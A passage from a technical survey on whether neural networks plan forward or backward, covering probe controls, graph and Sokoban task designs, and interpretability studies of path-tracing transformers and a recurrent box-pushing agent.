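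*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison into a statistical test. The researcher repeats the analysis on B randomised versions of the network and counts the number m that score at least as well as the real one. The estimated probability of getting such a score by chance is

p = (1 + m) / (B + 1)

With 99 random networks, p is 0.01 if none of them scores at least as high as the trained one and 0.05 if four do. A low p rules out an artefact of the network's design but not stored rules, because a network that learned such rules would also score better than a random one.

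The third control is a decoder too weak to plan by itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) notes that a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from activations that preserve the whole input. A probe that receives the robot's state and goal could therefore learn to plan and output its own answer instead of the network's.

To measure this, they compared a probe's accuracy on two tasks. The first was to identify parts of speech. In the second, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, so that a probe could score well only by memorising. They call the first accuracy minus the second selectivity.

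| Probe | Real task | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good on the real task, but the larger one can memorise almost anything. The equivalent test for the robot would be to give each combination of start and goal a random label and measure how many of these labels the probe can learn.

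Selectivity depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the activations came from a random network. Selectivity is therefore better for choosing between probes on one set of activations than for comparing layers or networks.

Whole plans are harder to test for, because a decoder has to produce many actions and could infer the later ones from the earlier ones. Arghal and colleagues built theirs to predict ten moves at once, so that no prediction could depend on another. They also tried decoders with one, two and four layers, reasoning that larger ones should consistently do better if the decoder were working out the route itself. The two-layer decoder did best overall. This is some evidence that the decoder wasn't working out the route, but it isn't decisive. They trained each decoder on only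 3,000 routes, and a large decoder can do worse just from having too few examples.

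## Choosing a task in which the directions of search can be told apart

If a task makes forward and backward search look the same, or makes one of them trivial, the experiment is uninformative even with good controls on the probe. Two of the most common test tasks have these problems.

In a tree, every node except the root has exactly one parent, so a network can start at the goal and look up each parent in turn until it reaches the root, without choosing between predecessors. The network that Brinkmann and colleagues studied does this on trees with 16 nodes. It moves backward, but the task cannot show whether it could choose between predecessors if a node had several.

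In an open grid, the agent can undo every move, so forward and backward search look alike. Away from the walls, 16 squares lie exactly four steps from the start, and 16 lie exactly four steps from the goal. A problem that is hard for one search is equally hard for the other, so a researcher cannot infer the direction of search from the network's errors.

Walls can break the symmetry between forward and backward search. Ren, Ichter and Majumdar (2024), in *Thinking Forward and Backward*, give the example of a bedroom at the end of a long, narrow hallway. If the hallway is one square wide, a search going four steps back from the bedroom reaches 4 squares, while one going four steps forward from the middle of a large room reaches 40. To measure the asymmetry of each problem, they counted the steps taken by a breadth-first search, which tries shorter paths first, from each end. OpenAI's GPT-4o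 generally did better in a given direction when the search in that direction took fewer steps.

Ren and colleagues' results also show why researchers should not test for direction by asking for the answer in reverse. In one set of 12-node directed graphs, GPT-4o found the shortest path in 62.5% of problems when it wrote the path forward, and in 29% when it wrote it backward from the goal. They then had the model flip each problem by swapping start and goal and reversing every edge, and write the path for the flipped problem forward. It succeeded in 67% of problems, about as often as on the originals. The flipped problem contains the same path reversed, so most of the drop came from writing backward and not from the graphs.

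### Graphs that favour one direction

If three edges leave each node of a graph and one enters, four steps forward from the start reach 3⁴ = 81 nodes, while four steps back from the goal reach 1. Reversing every edge swaps the counts. The original graph should therefore be harder for a network that searches forward, and the reversed graph harder for one that searches backward.

The reversed graph is a poor planning problem, though, because each node has only one exit, so the network can write the path by following edges without using the goal. A useful test needs choices in both directions, such as three exits and two entrances at each node.

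| Graph | Nodes four steps forward | Nodes four steps back |
|---|---|---|
| open grid | 16 | 16 |
| 3 exits, 1 entrance | 81 | 1 |
| 1 exit, 3 entrances | 1 | 81 |
| 3 exits, 2 entrances | 81 | 16 |
| 2 exits, 3 entrances | 16 | 81 |

No finite graph can have more exits than entrances at every node, because every edge that leaves one node enters another. The graph with three exits and two entrances can be built in five layers of 16, 24, 36, 54 and 81 nodes, with the branching ending at the last layer. Each node in the first layer has a code of four digits, each 0 or 1. The first step replaces the first digit with 0, 1 or 2, the second step replaces the second digit in the same way, and so on. Exactly one path leads from any node in the first layer to any node in the last. The network is given random names for the nodes instead of their codes.

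In this graph, a forward search visits 116 nodes that a backward search doesn't, and misses 26 that a backward search visits. A network that searches forward from the start should mark some of the 116 as reached, and doesn't need to mark the 26 as leading to the goal. This test doesn't work for a network that computes connections between all nodes at once, because such a network would represent both groups.

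The graph has 211 nodes and 390 edges, which may be too many. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* reports that small transformers became much less likely to learn as graphs grew, and the networks whose internals it examined handled at most 41 nodes. A two-step version needs only 19 nodes and 30 edges, but its counts are 9 and 4, a much smaller difference.

### Switches and irreversible moves

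Irrelevant switches make forward search harder without affecting backward search, as the lamps do in the robot's world. If the agent can flip any of ten switches at any time, a node with three exits has 13 possible actions. There are then 13⁴ = 28,561 possible four-step sequences of actions, instead of 3⁴ = 81. In most path-finding tasks, however, the goal is a single node, and so a complete state. If each node includes the switch settings, the goal specifies them too, and backward search also has to deal with them.

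Irreversible moves also separate the directions, because the backward step is a move that the agent cannot make. In Sokoban the player can push boxes but not pull them, so a wrong move can make the puzzle unsolvable (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*). The reverse of a push is a pull, in which the player steps back and the box follows. A push needs a free square on each side of the box, while a pull needs two free squares in a row on the same side.

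For example, a box in a corner can be pulled out but not pushed out. A forward search will generate positions in which a box is stuck in a non-target corner, and has to recognise that they are unsolvable. A backward search never generates these positions, because the player would have to stand inside the wall to pull a box into the corner. If a network represents pushes into non-target corners as options before rejecting them, at least part of its search probably runs forward.

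### The shortcut on star graphs

A network can also fail to learn any search because of how it is trained. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) showed this with star graphs, in which several arms of equal length run outward from a central start node and the goal is the end of one arm. The network is given a list of edges, the start and the goal, and then writes the path. Going forward, it has to choose only at the first step, while going backward from the goal involves no choice because every node on an arm has one parent.

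Language models usually learn by predicting each token from the true text before it. When the network learns to predict a node on the path, it is therefore given the correct path up to that point. From the second step on, it can find the edge that starts at the previous node and copy the node at the other end, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's cues. Once the network has learned this rule, it can learn to plan only from the first step.

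They trained transformers and Mamba, a recurrent design, on 200,000 star graphs with random names. On new graphs of the same shape with d arms, the networks chose the right arm about 1/d of the time, which is chance. To check that copying was responsible, they supplied a random first step. In nearly every setting, the networks followed the arm containing that step to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

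Averaging accuracy over all the steps would hide this failure. With two arms and four steps, a network that guesses the first node and copies the other three gets 87.5% of the nodes right during training, but finds the right path only half the time.

The first step is hard to learn by itself because the network gets no credit for a partly correct method. To find the first node, it has to trace back along the arm and get every step right. With ten possible operations at each of four steps, there would be 10⁴ = 10,000 combinations. Under Bachmann and Nagarajan's assumptions, a combination with one wrong operation does no better than one with four wrong operations. When they had the networks write the path from the goal to the start instead, even networks trained from scratch solved the task. Each step was then a single lookup with its own correct answer to learn from.

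Later work revised part of this explanation. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) trained networks to predict only the first node, so they had no revealed answer to copy from, and they still failed. Copying therefore hinders learning only indirectly, because the network solves the later steps by copying and loses the chance to learn from them how to trace an arm.

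*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) then showed that ordinary left-to-right transformers can learn the task on small graphs after modest changes, such as hiding parts of the revealed answer, mixing arms of different lengths, or training on arms with side branches before testing on plain ones. None worked well as the graphs grew. In another experiment, the networks had to list the first and last node of every arm before answering. They could usually name the nodes at one end but not match them with those at the other, and only 4 of 80 runs learned the task. Frydenlund concludes that the hard part is rebuilding an arm from shuffled edges, not choosing between arms. A network that performs at chance on star graphs may therefore have failed to learn how the edges connect, which would stop it searching in either direction.

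### Why branching at every step helps

If the path branches at every step, the previous node doesn't determine the next one, so copying an edge is not enough. In a binary tree with a path of four steps, the network has to choose between two children three times, and it can read the fourth node, the goal, in the prompt. Choosing at random would find the path one time in eight.

The three choices also give the network easier problems to learn from. To make the last choice, it only has to find the goal's parent. The second choice requires tracing two steps back from the goal, and the first requires three. A star graph with arms of the same length has only the three-step problem.

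*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares two-armed stars with binary trees. On the stars, accuracy under ordinary training stayed at 50% however much data the network saw. On the trees, accuracy rose with more data or a larger network, although training the network to predict several tokens at once usually did better still.

Binary trees remove the copying shortcut, but a backward search through them still has no choices to make. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* describes a way of building graphs that avoids both problems. The method starts with a chain from start to goal, then adds other chains from the start that are at least as long, so that the network cannot rule them out early. At this point the start is the only node without a parent and every other node has exactly one, which a network could exploit. The method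 therefore adds nodes that lead into the start, and other nodes with up to three parents and three children.

It also varies how many steps the network has to look ahead, with each number equally common. In ordinary random graphs, one or two steps are usually enough, and networks trained on them did badly when they had to look further. Networks trained on the constructed graphs did almost perfectly on those graphs, on random graphs and on star graphs.

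### What the network reads, and in what order

The order of the edges in the prompt can reveal the path. Frydenlund (2024) shuffled whole arms but kept the edges within each arm in order. The network could then find the goal in the list and look back a fixed number of positions to the first node, however long the arm was. With two arms, all 11 runs learned the task this way, and none did with individually shuffled edges.

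The order in which edges are listed can also favour one direction of search. A left-to-right transformer passes information only from earlier tokens to later ones. Listing edges from start to goal suits a forward search, because each edge's representation can include information about the nodes before it, and listing them from goal to start suits a backward search for the same reason. Random order removes this bias but makes the task harder, because the network needs one rule for when the next edge comes earlier in the list and another for when it comes later. Frydenlund (2025) found that networks could learn the star task when each arm's edges stayed in order but were mixed in with those of other arms, which prevents a network from solving the task by looking back a fixed distance.

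A left-to-right transformer also cannot use a goal it has not yet read, so the positions of the start and goal in the prompt limit what it can do while it reads the edges.

| Order of the prompt | Possible search at the edge tokens |
|---|---|
| edges, then start and goal | connections between nodes in general, but no search from this start or goal |
| goal, edges, start | backward from the goal |
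| start, edges, goal | forward from the start |
| start and goal, then edges | either direction |

In Frydenlund (2024), moving the start and goal ahead of the edges raised the share of successful runs with three ordered arms from 36% to 100%, but did not help when the edges were fully shuffled.

Brinkmann and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both use prompts that list the edges, then the goal, then the start, so the network has already read the goal when it makes its first prediction at the start token. If the start came before the goal, the start token couldn't read the goal and could take part only in a forward search. Backward search at a particular token may therefore be due more to the order of the prompt than to what the network would otherwise learn. Researchers can check this by training separate networks on different orders. The problem doesn't arise for the networks in *Transformers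 Struggle to Learn to Search*, because every token can read every other.

The test graphs also have to be new. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) distinguishes star tasks that give the network a new, randomly named graph each time from tasks that draw every example from one fixed graph, which the network memorises during training. A network that has memorised the graph may also have stored routes through it, and could then answer without searching. Brinkmann and colleagues tested their network on 15,000 trees that it had not seen in training.

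### A checklist

| Design choice | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| at least two exits and two entrances at nodes along the path | a chain of forced lookups that looks like a search |
| unequal numbers of exits and entrances, tested again with every edge reversed | forward and backward search being equally hard |
| switches that most goals leave open and a few mention | unguided forward search, and a network that has learned to ignore all switches |
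| irreversible moves | a backward search that reuses the forward moves |
| a branch at every step of the path | copying the next edge from the revealed answer |
| a separate score for the first step | a high average that hides guessing |
| wrong branches at least as long as the right one | eliminating branches because they end early |
| paths of varying length, shuffled edges and random names | reading the path from positions or names |
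| new graphs in the test | stored routes |
| networks trained on different prompt orders | a direction that the prompt forces on the network |
| answers written from start to goal, including for reversed problems | mistaking the order of writing for the direction of search |

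## Testing for backward steps: transformers that trace paths from the goal

Two groups have looked inside transformers for backward search on path-finding tasks. Brinkmann and colleagues studied a network that finds paths through trees, and Huang and colleagues studied networks trained on star graphs. In both kinds of graph, a backward search reaches only one node at each step, which limits what the experiments can show but makes the prediction precise.

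### A network that climbs trees

The tree network reads a list of edges, then the goal, then the root, and writes the path from the root to the goal. Each edge lists the parent before the child, and the goal is always a leaf (a node without children). The network has six layers with one attention head each, and 1.2 million parameters. Brinkmann and colleagues trained it on 150,000 random 16-node trees in which no node has more than two children. On new trees it wrote the whole path correctly 99.7% of the time. Their formula gives about 2 × 10²⁰ labelled trees of this size, so the network cannot have memorised them.

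One of their example trees has root 9 and goal 11, and branches only at the root:

- 9 → 1 → 5 → 13 → 15 → 0 → 6 → 12 → 10 → 11
- 9 → 7 → 8 → 14 → 4 → 3 → 2

Suppose the network has written the path as far as node 15, which is five edges from the goal, node 11. In layer 1, the attention head copies each parent into the position of the child that follows it, so a single position holds the whole edge. At the last position, where the network predicts the next node, the same head copies in the goal. Probes for the goal at that position scored 0.03 before layer 1 and 1.00 after it.

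The climb starts in layer 2. The head at the last position attends to the edge whose child is 11 and copies that edge's parent, 10. In layer 3 it attends to the edge whose child is 10 and copies 12. Layer 4 adds 6, layer 5 adds 0, and layer 6 reaches 15, where the path written so far ends. The next node to write is 0, the child of 15 on this path.

Brinkmann and colleagues call these deduction heads, after induction heads, a common pattern in language models. An induction head finds an earlier copy of the current token and copies the token after it, while a deduction head copies the token before it. The deduction head works only because layer 1 has already put the parent and child in the same token position, so the head can search by child and copy the parent.

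In planning terms, a move from A to B has the precondition at-A, adds at-B and deletes at-A. Regressing {at-B} through this move gives {at-A}, so each deduction head carries out one step of goal regression.

### Swapping between trees

If this account is right, the head in layer ℓ writes the node that is ℓ − 1 edges above the goal, and nothing else it writes matters. In the example, the head in layer 4 should write 6. Its output should then be interchangeable with its output on any other tree where 6 is three edges above the goal, even if the other tree has a different goal and a different root. Using causal scrubbing, the method described earlier, Brinkmann and colleagues made such swaps for each head and measured how much of the network's performance survived:

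(L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random)

Each L is a loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces. L_model is the loss of the intact network, L_scrubbed is the loss after the swap, and L_random is the loss of a network that scores every token equally. A result of 1 means the swap did not change the loss.

The result was close to 1 for paths of up to five edges. This is much stronger evidence than a probe could give, because the swap changes everything except the 6.

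On longer paths, the heads in the first four layers still mostly fitted the description, but those in the last two layers did not. Swapping the outputs of these later heads led the network to make confident wrong predictions.

Brinkmann and colleagues also replaced the final layers with a linear map trained to predict the next node, and plotted its best guess after each layer for four example trees. The plots illustrate the climb up the tree but add little evidence beyond the swaps.

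### Chains in spare positions

The goal in the example tree is nine edges from the root. With six layers, the network can climb from the goal only as far as node 15, four edges short of the root, so climbing alone can't determine whether the path starts with 1 or 7. The network has two other mechanisms for such cases, and the regression template doesn't predict either of them.

The first is that the network climbs from several nodes in parallel. As working memory, it uses positions whose contents it no longer needs, such as commas or tokens it has already copied elsewhere. Brinkmann and colleagues call these register tokens. In each one, the deduction heads climb from another node in the tree. For example, one position could climb from 0 through 15, 13 and 5 to 1 by layer 5. The last position has also reached 0 by then, so in layer 6 it could copy the whole chain and find that 1 leads to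 the goal.

A probe recovered these chains from the spare positions after layer 4 with an F1 score of 92.8 out of 100 (F1 penalizes both missed and false detections). The researchers used the network's own attention to work out which chain each position should hold, so the probe confirms only that the copied nodes are still in the activations.

To test whether the network uses them, they replaced the activations at the spare positions after layer 4 with activations from another tree. They looked only at points where the network had to choose between children, in 10 runs of 1,000 examples. The replacement had no effect when the goal was up to four edges away, a minimal effect at five, and a significant one beyond that. The test is well designed because short paths serve as a control. The replacement should do harm only on long paths, and its effect begins at about the distance where the main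 climb runs out of layers.

The spare positions start from nodes that are set before the network processes the goal. Across 1,000 trees, each position usually started from the same node every time. Position 36, for instance, mostly climbed from node 6, and started elsewhere only if node 6 was a leaf or had not yet appeared in the list. Brinkmann and colleagues call these starting nodes subgoals, but they are not subgoals in the planning sense, because the path to the goal need not pass through them. The network computes many chains in advance, and some turn out to be useful.

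### A forward check for dead ends

The second mechanism is a one-step lookahead. The heads in the last two layers attend to every edge except those leaving the current node. Attending to an edge lowers the score of its child as the next token and raises the score of its parent. The mechanism also lowers the score of every node already on the written path.

If each of these effects counts as one point, and every node that isn't a leaf has one child, the totals for nodes not yet on the path are:

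| Node | Effect as a child | Effect as a parent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| child of the current node, not a leaf | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| child of the current node, leaf | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| elsewhere, not a leaf | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| elsewhere, leaf | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The network therefore favours a child that has children of its own over a leaf. This rule doesn't use the goal. It would be wrong one step from the goal, which is itself a leaf, but there the climb has already found the answer. The rule can't help in the example tree, because 1 and 7 both have children.

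Probes for the current node's children scored 0 out of 100 after layer 4, 48 after layer 5 and 98 after layer 6. So the network finds these children last, after it has traced most of the path back from the goal, whereas one would expect a forward search to start with them.

Brinkmann and colleagues then repeated the swapping test without changing what the last two heads read from the edges and the spare positions. This recovered most of the performance on paths of all lengths. The test is weaker than the first because leaving more of the network untouched always helps performance. It shows where the remaining computation happens, but does little to confirm how it works.

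### Which signatures the tree network meets

| Signature | Result |
|---|---|
| Steps near the goal appear first | met, at one edge per layer, for paths of up to five edges |
| Early computation depends on the goal and not the start | met by the main climb; the chains in spare positions depend on neither |
| Irrelevant facts are absent from the plan representation | not met: spare positions hold chains that may have nothing to do with the goal |
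| Two partial plans meet | chains merge, but all of them run backward |
| Effort grows with backward branching | not testable, because each node has one parent |

The first two results are good evidence of backward chaining, and the swaps make that evidence causal. But the network works backward from the goal only when the path is short enough. Otherwise it relies on chains it would have computed for any goal, plus a rule of thumb.

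Brinkmann and colleagues trained the network on shuffled edge lists, but analysed it only on lists that run from the bottom of the tree up to the root. At each position, the network can use only the edges listed so far, so the order affects which chains it can build at the spare positions. They report preliminary observations of similar mechanisms for other orders, with minor variations such as different spare positions.

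### Training a network to predict several tokens ahead

Huang and colleagues asked why some training methods produce backward reasoning and others don't. Under multi-token prediction, the network has several output heads, each predicting a different one of the next few tokens from the same activations. It answers questions using only the first head, so the extra predictions matter only during training.

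On star graphs with two arms and five nodes on each path, predicting two tokens instead of one raised accuracy from 50% to 100% with 500,000 training examples. On 3-SAT, in which the network has to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, predicting seven tokens ahead raised accuracy from 10% to 87%. Nobody examined the activations of the 3-SAT networks, so the accuracy gain is not evidence about the direction of their reasoning.

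To explain the result on stars, Huang and colleagues analysed a simplified two-layer transformer on the smallest case, with two arms and three nodes on each path. For example, if the edges are 3→6, 6→0, 3→7 and 7→2, the goal is 0 and the start is 3, the network has to answer 6.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 3 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
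| Copied in by layer 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 0 |

In layer 1, every position copies the token just before it. The last position therefore receives the goal, 0. Position 4, where the goal appears in the edge list, receives the goal's parent, 6.

In layer 2, the last position looks for the other places where 0 appears, which are positions 4 and 9. A learned negative weight blocks position 9, the goal's place in the question, so the last position reads what layer 1 copied into position 4, which is the answer. The tree network starts its climb with the same two operations, joining each edge in one place and then taking one deduction step.

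### Why the extra prediction helps

Layer 1 has to learn to copy the previous token. With two-token prediction, the second output head reads layer 1's output directly and has to predict the goal, which is the second token of the answer. The goal is always at position 9, while any given position in the edge list contains it in at most a quarter of the examples. Training therefore increases layer 1's attention to the previous position. Once layer 1 reliably copies the previous token, layer 2 only has to learn to match identical tokens.

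With ordinary training, layer 1 receives a training signal only through layer 2, which at first gives every position the same weight. The correct answer is the middle node, 6 in the example. It appears at each position in the edge list in a quarter of the examples, but never at position 9, which always holds the goal. Training therefore pushes layer 1's attention away from the previous position and towards the edge list. Huang and colleagues prove that this happens at the start of training, even though the network can represent the correct solution.

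The proof assumes a simplified setting in which layer 1 can attend only by relative position and is trained first, then frozen while layer 2 learns. Real training updates all layers at once. However, the two-layer networks that Huang and colleagues trained developed the predicted attention pattern only with two-token prediction.

The paper also shows that the proven mechanism is very limited. After writing 6, the network should write 0, but layer 1 still copies the goal and layer 2 still finds its parent, so the mechanism outputs 6 again. The error is large, but training barely corrects it because the gradient there is close to zero. The mechanism also never uses the start. With three nodes on each path, the goal's parent is always the right first step, so the network doesn't have to check whether it has reached the start.

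Huang and colleagues then studied a standard transformer with eight layers and 25 million parameters, trained on stars with five arms and five nodes on each path.

| | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Where attention mainly goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97% | 20% | start node, layers 7 and 8 |
| Three tokens ahead | 100% | 100% | goal node, layers 3 and 4 |

They conclude that this confirms backward reasoning in the larger network, but the evidence is weak. The attention figures are averages over all eight heads and 544 examples, and they were not tested by intervening on the network. Any network that solves the task has to read the goal, including one that traces every arm forward and then checks which one ends there. To show a backward search, one would have to find that the intermediate nodes appear in order from the goal, and then swap them between graphs as Brinkmann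 and colleagues did.

### Later evidence for and against

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, offer a partial replication with ordinary training. They trained an eight-layer transformer with 1.6 million parameters to predict only the first node on the path, at a fixed path length. It learned to solve stars whose goal was three edges from the start, but not four or more. This fits the failure of ordinary training in Huang and colleagues' experiments, where the goal was four edges away. Xu and colleagues left out stars whose goal is two edges away, the case Huang and colleagues' proof covers, because the network can solve them just by returning the goal's parent.

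To look for backward search, Xu and colleagues measured what share of the network's attention to edges went to the correct arm. Every network that failed had a share of 1/k, which is what it would be if attention were spread evenly over k arms. Networks that succeeded with three or more arms had a much higher share, and their attention maps seemed to follow the path back from the goal. The share can't establish direction by itself, since it counts attention to the correct arm in any order, but it does suggest that the successful networks were not tracing all the arms equally.

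With two arms, the share was about one half whether the network succeeded or failed. Xu and colleagues suggest that the network could follow one arm forward and choose the other if the first doesn't end at the goal. Two-armed stars are therefore a poor test of direction, and most of Huang and colleagues' star experiments used them.

Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned large language models on the same task. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B learned to solve star graphs with the goal up to five edges away without writing out any steps, and the strategy then worked for up to eight edges. On longer paths, 95% of the wrong answers from a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, were nodes further along the correct arm. A model that traces the path back from the goal but runs out of layers would be expected to make this error. But this evidence is only behavioural, and the larger models made fewer errors of this kind.

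The strongest counter-example comes from graphs in which nodes can have several parents. The networks in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* merged the sets of connected nodes described earlier instead of climbing from the goal. The researchers found this by changing individual attention weights to see which ones affected the answer, then replacing node names in the input to see which names each of those weights depended on. They counted the merging algorithm as present only if an unbroken series of merges linked every node on the path to the output. The merging algorithm explained almost all of the 2,000 graphs they tested.

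The method counted only merging, or copying from nodes reachable from the start or goal, so it could have missed other mechanisms. These networks also let every token attend to every other, so they differ from the tree network in more than the number of parents. Still, the tree network does something similar in its spare positions, starting from nodes unrelated to the goal and merging the results.

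There is a theoretical reason to expect this. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, prove that a simplified transformer with L layers can work out which nodes are connected in graphs up to 3ᴸ steps across by computing connections between all pairs of nodes, without using a goal. Six layers would be enough for 729 steps, while the one-edge-per-layer climb covers five. They also show that the network learns this exact method when trained on graphs within its capacity, but learns a rule of thumb based on how many edges each node has when trained on larger ones. The tree network's preference for children that aren't leaves is a similar rule, and it too helps where the path is too long for the climb.

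A network whose early layers represent each node's parent is not necessarily working backward from the goal, because a forward search can also represent parents. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) describes a two-layer transformer that searches forward, depth first, writing out its moves. Its first layer makes information about predecessors available, and its second layer has competing heads for moving forward and for backtracking.

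One layer can be enough for a network that writes out the path from the goal. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* constructs a one-layer transformer in which a single head attends to the current node's parent and writes it as the next token. Each token takes one lookup, so the path can be as long as the tree allows. The tree network has to do all these lookups in the forward pass for a single token, so its depth limits how far up the tree it can trace.

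### What these experiments leave untested

The regression rule has three parts that path-finding on trees and stars doesn't test.

The first is actions with several preconditions. Moving along an edge has only one precondition, so the subgoal is always a single fact. The robot's subgoal {in-A, open} has two facts, and a network would have to keep track of both while it worked on either. A deduction head copies one parent into one position, and none of these experiments shows whether a network can learn to copy two preconditions and keep them together.

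The second is delete effects. Moving from A to B deletes at-A, but the subgoal contains only at-B, so the delete check never rules out a move. A deduction head selects edges by where they lead, which corresponds to checking what an action adds. In the earlier example of the key that breaks in the lock, it would still select unlock as the last step.

The third is a choice between predecessors. If two edges lead to the current node, a deduction head would probably attend to both and copy a blend of the two parents. The next layer would have to look up the parents of both, and the network would need some way to drop the ones that don't lead back to the start. It might keep a set of nodes, or follow one branch and ignore the others. It might also not start from the goal at all, like the networks trained on graphs whose nodes could have several parents.

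Researchers could test the third with the graph described earlier, which has three exits and two entrances per node. The swapping test would need a new hypothesis, that the head in layer ℓ writes the set of all nodes ℓ − 1 steps back from the goal. Two graphs would be interchangeable at that layer only if they had the same set. The set doubles in size with each step back, so random graphs would almost never match, and the researchers would have to construct matching pairs.

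## Testing for two frontiers: a box-pushing network

The transformers in the previous section traced paths back from the goal or merged partial paths from many places. The best-supported claim that a network searches from both ends concerns Sokoban, in which the player must push four boxes onto four targets. Bush and colleagues decoded a Sokoban network's plans with probes and then edited them. Taufeeque and colleagues later found the plans in individual channels of a similar network and looked in its weights for the rules that extend those plans.

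### How the network computes

Both groups used a design from 2019 called DRC. It has three layers, and each layer keeps 32 channels, which are grids of numbers with one entry for each square of the board. At each tick, a layer updates the numbers at a square using the 3 × 3 patch around it, the layer below and an encoded picture of the board. The top layer's output feeds the bottom layer at the next tick. The network runs for three ticks per move, so its three layers give it nine steps of computation before it acts.

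Because of the 3 × 3 patches, detailed information spreads only about one square per step. Any plan connecting a distant box to a target therefore has to form gradually, whatever algorithm the network has learned.

Training used reinforcement learning, with a reward for solving a level and a small penalty for every move. The network has no built-in search procedure or model of what a move does. The two groups trained separate networks, one for 250 million moves and the other for 2 billion. A result about one therefore applies to the other only if networks of this design tend to learn the same solution.

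### A board full of arrows

Bush and colleagues trained two kinds of probe. For each square, the box probe predicts the direction in which a box will next leave that square, or that none will. The agent probe predicts the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or that it never will. The labels come from what happens in the rest of the game.

Each probe uses only 160 parameters to map the 32 numbers at a single square in one layer to one of five answers. Applying a probe to every square produces a board of arrows that usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. Probes trained on the raw board did much worse, even when given a 3 × 3 patch. Giving the activation probes the larger patch hardly helped, so the information about a square is mostly stored at that square.

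In the first few ticks of a game, arrows appear next to boxes and next to targets, and both kinds of segment lengthen until they join. In one example, a route extends backward from the lower-right target between the first and fifth ticks until it reaches a box. Bush and colleagues show five examples of growth from boxes and five from targets, on levels they designed to make the growth easy to see. They call this evidence for the direction of search qualitative.

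Example boards like these are weak evidence of planning direction because the start and end of a route, like the robot's final step into room C, are often the easiest parts to predict. A box in a corridor can often leave in only one useful direction, and a target against a wall may allow only one final push.

Other examples suggest the network isn't recalling stored solutions. Routes still formed when the level had five or six boxes, or when the agent wasn't on the board. When the researchers added a wall across an obvious route partway through a game, the arrows moved to a different route.

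The decoded plans improved when the network was given 15 extra ticks by making it wait for five moves at the start of 1,000 games. But the labels are the network's own later moves, so the improvement shows only that the arrows settle on what the network is going to do. The second group's network did make better moves with extra time, solving 76.6% of medium-difficulty levels normally and 81.3% after six waiting moves. Many kinds of iterative computation would benefit from extra time, including a search from one end.

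### Steering the network onto the longer route

To test whether the arrows affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The routes were for the agent in half of the levels and for a box in the other half. The network normally takes the short route.

The researchers added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations on squares along the short route. At the start of the long route, they also added the direction for the arrow that leads along it. They counted a success when the network solved the level by the long route. They tested 200 levels of each type, made by rotating and reflecting 25 originals. The baseline was the random directions described earlier.

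| Layer | Agent's route, probe | Agent's route, random | Box's route, probe | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe directions beat the random ones in every layer, so the network uses the information the probes decode. The evidence is strongest for box routes in layer 3 and weakest in layer 1, where the gap is only about 25 percentage points. The random baseline for the agent's route also varies widely, with standard deviations above 30 percentage points across five random directions.

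None of this shows which way the network searches, because a network that built routes only from the boxes would probably respond to these edits in the same way. To test direction, one could change one arrow in the middle of a route and check whether the change spreads towards the box, the target or both.

### Channels that hold the plan

Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels of their network by hand and found that many hold the plan directly, so it can be read without a probe. For example, a high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box will be pushed right from that square. Some channels use low values instead.

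| Type of channel | Number |
|---|---|
| box movement in one direction | 20 |
| agent movement in one direction | 10 |
| movement in several directions combined | 29 |
| the agent's next move | 8 |
| locations of targets, boxes or the agent | 8 |
| no clear meaning | 21 |

The first three types, 59 channels in all, are the path channels. Some predict moves up to about 10 steps ahead, and others predict 10 to 50 steps ahead. The network needs both when two boxes will cross the same square in different directions. The long-term channel stores the later push until the earlier one is over, and then the short-term channel stores it.

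To test whether the plan is stored in the path channels, the researchers erased what a channel had carried over from earlier moves and recomputed its value from the latest view of the board, so it could still respond to the board but had no memory. Doing this to all 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing it to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also did this to a random 37 of the path channels, which reduced the solve rate by 41.3%, about four times the reduction from the 37 other channels.

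### Good predictions, weak control

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, used probes on the same network. The table gives each probe's prediction score and how often edits based on that probe changed the action as intended, alongside the later results for channels.

| What the probe or channel represents | Probe's prediction score (F1) | Probe edits, average | Probe edits, best case | Channel edits |
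|---|---|---|---|---|
| direction of a box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% | 86.3% |
| direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% | 53.2% |
| which box moves next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% | |
| which target comes next | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% | |

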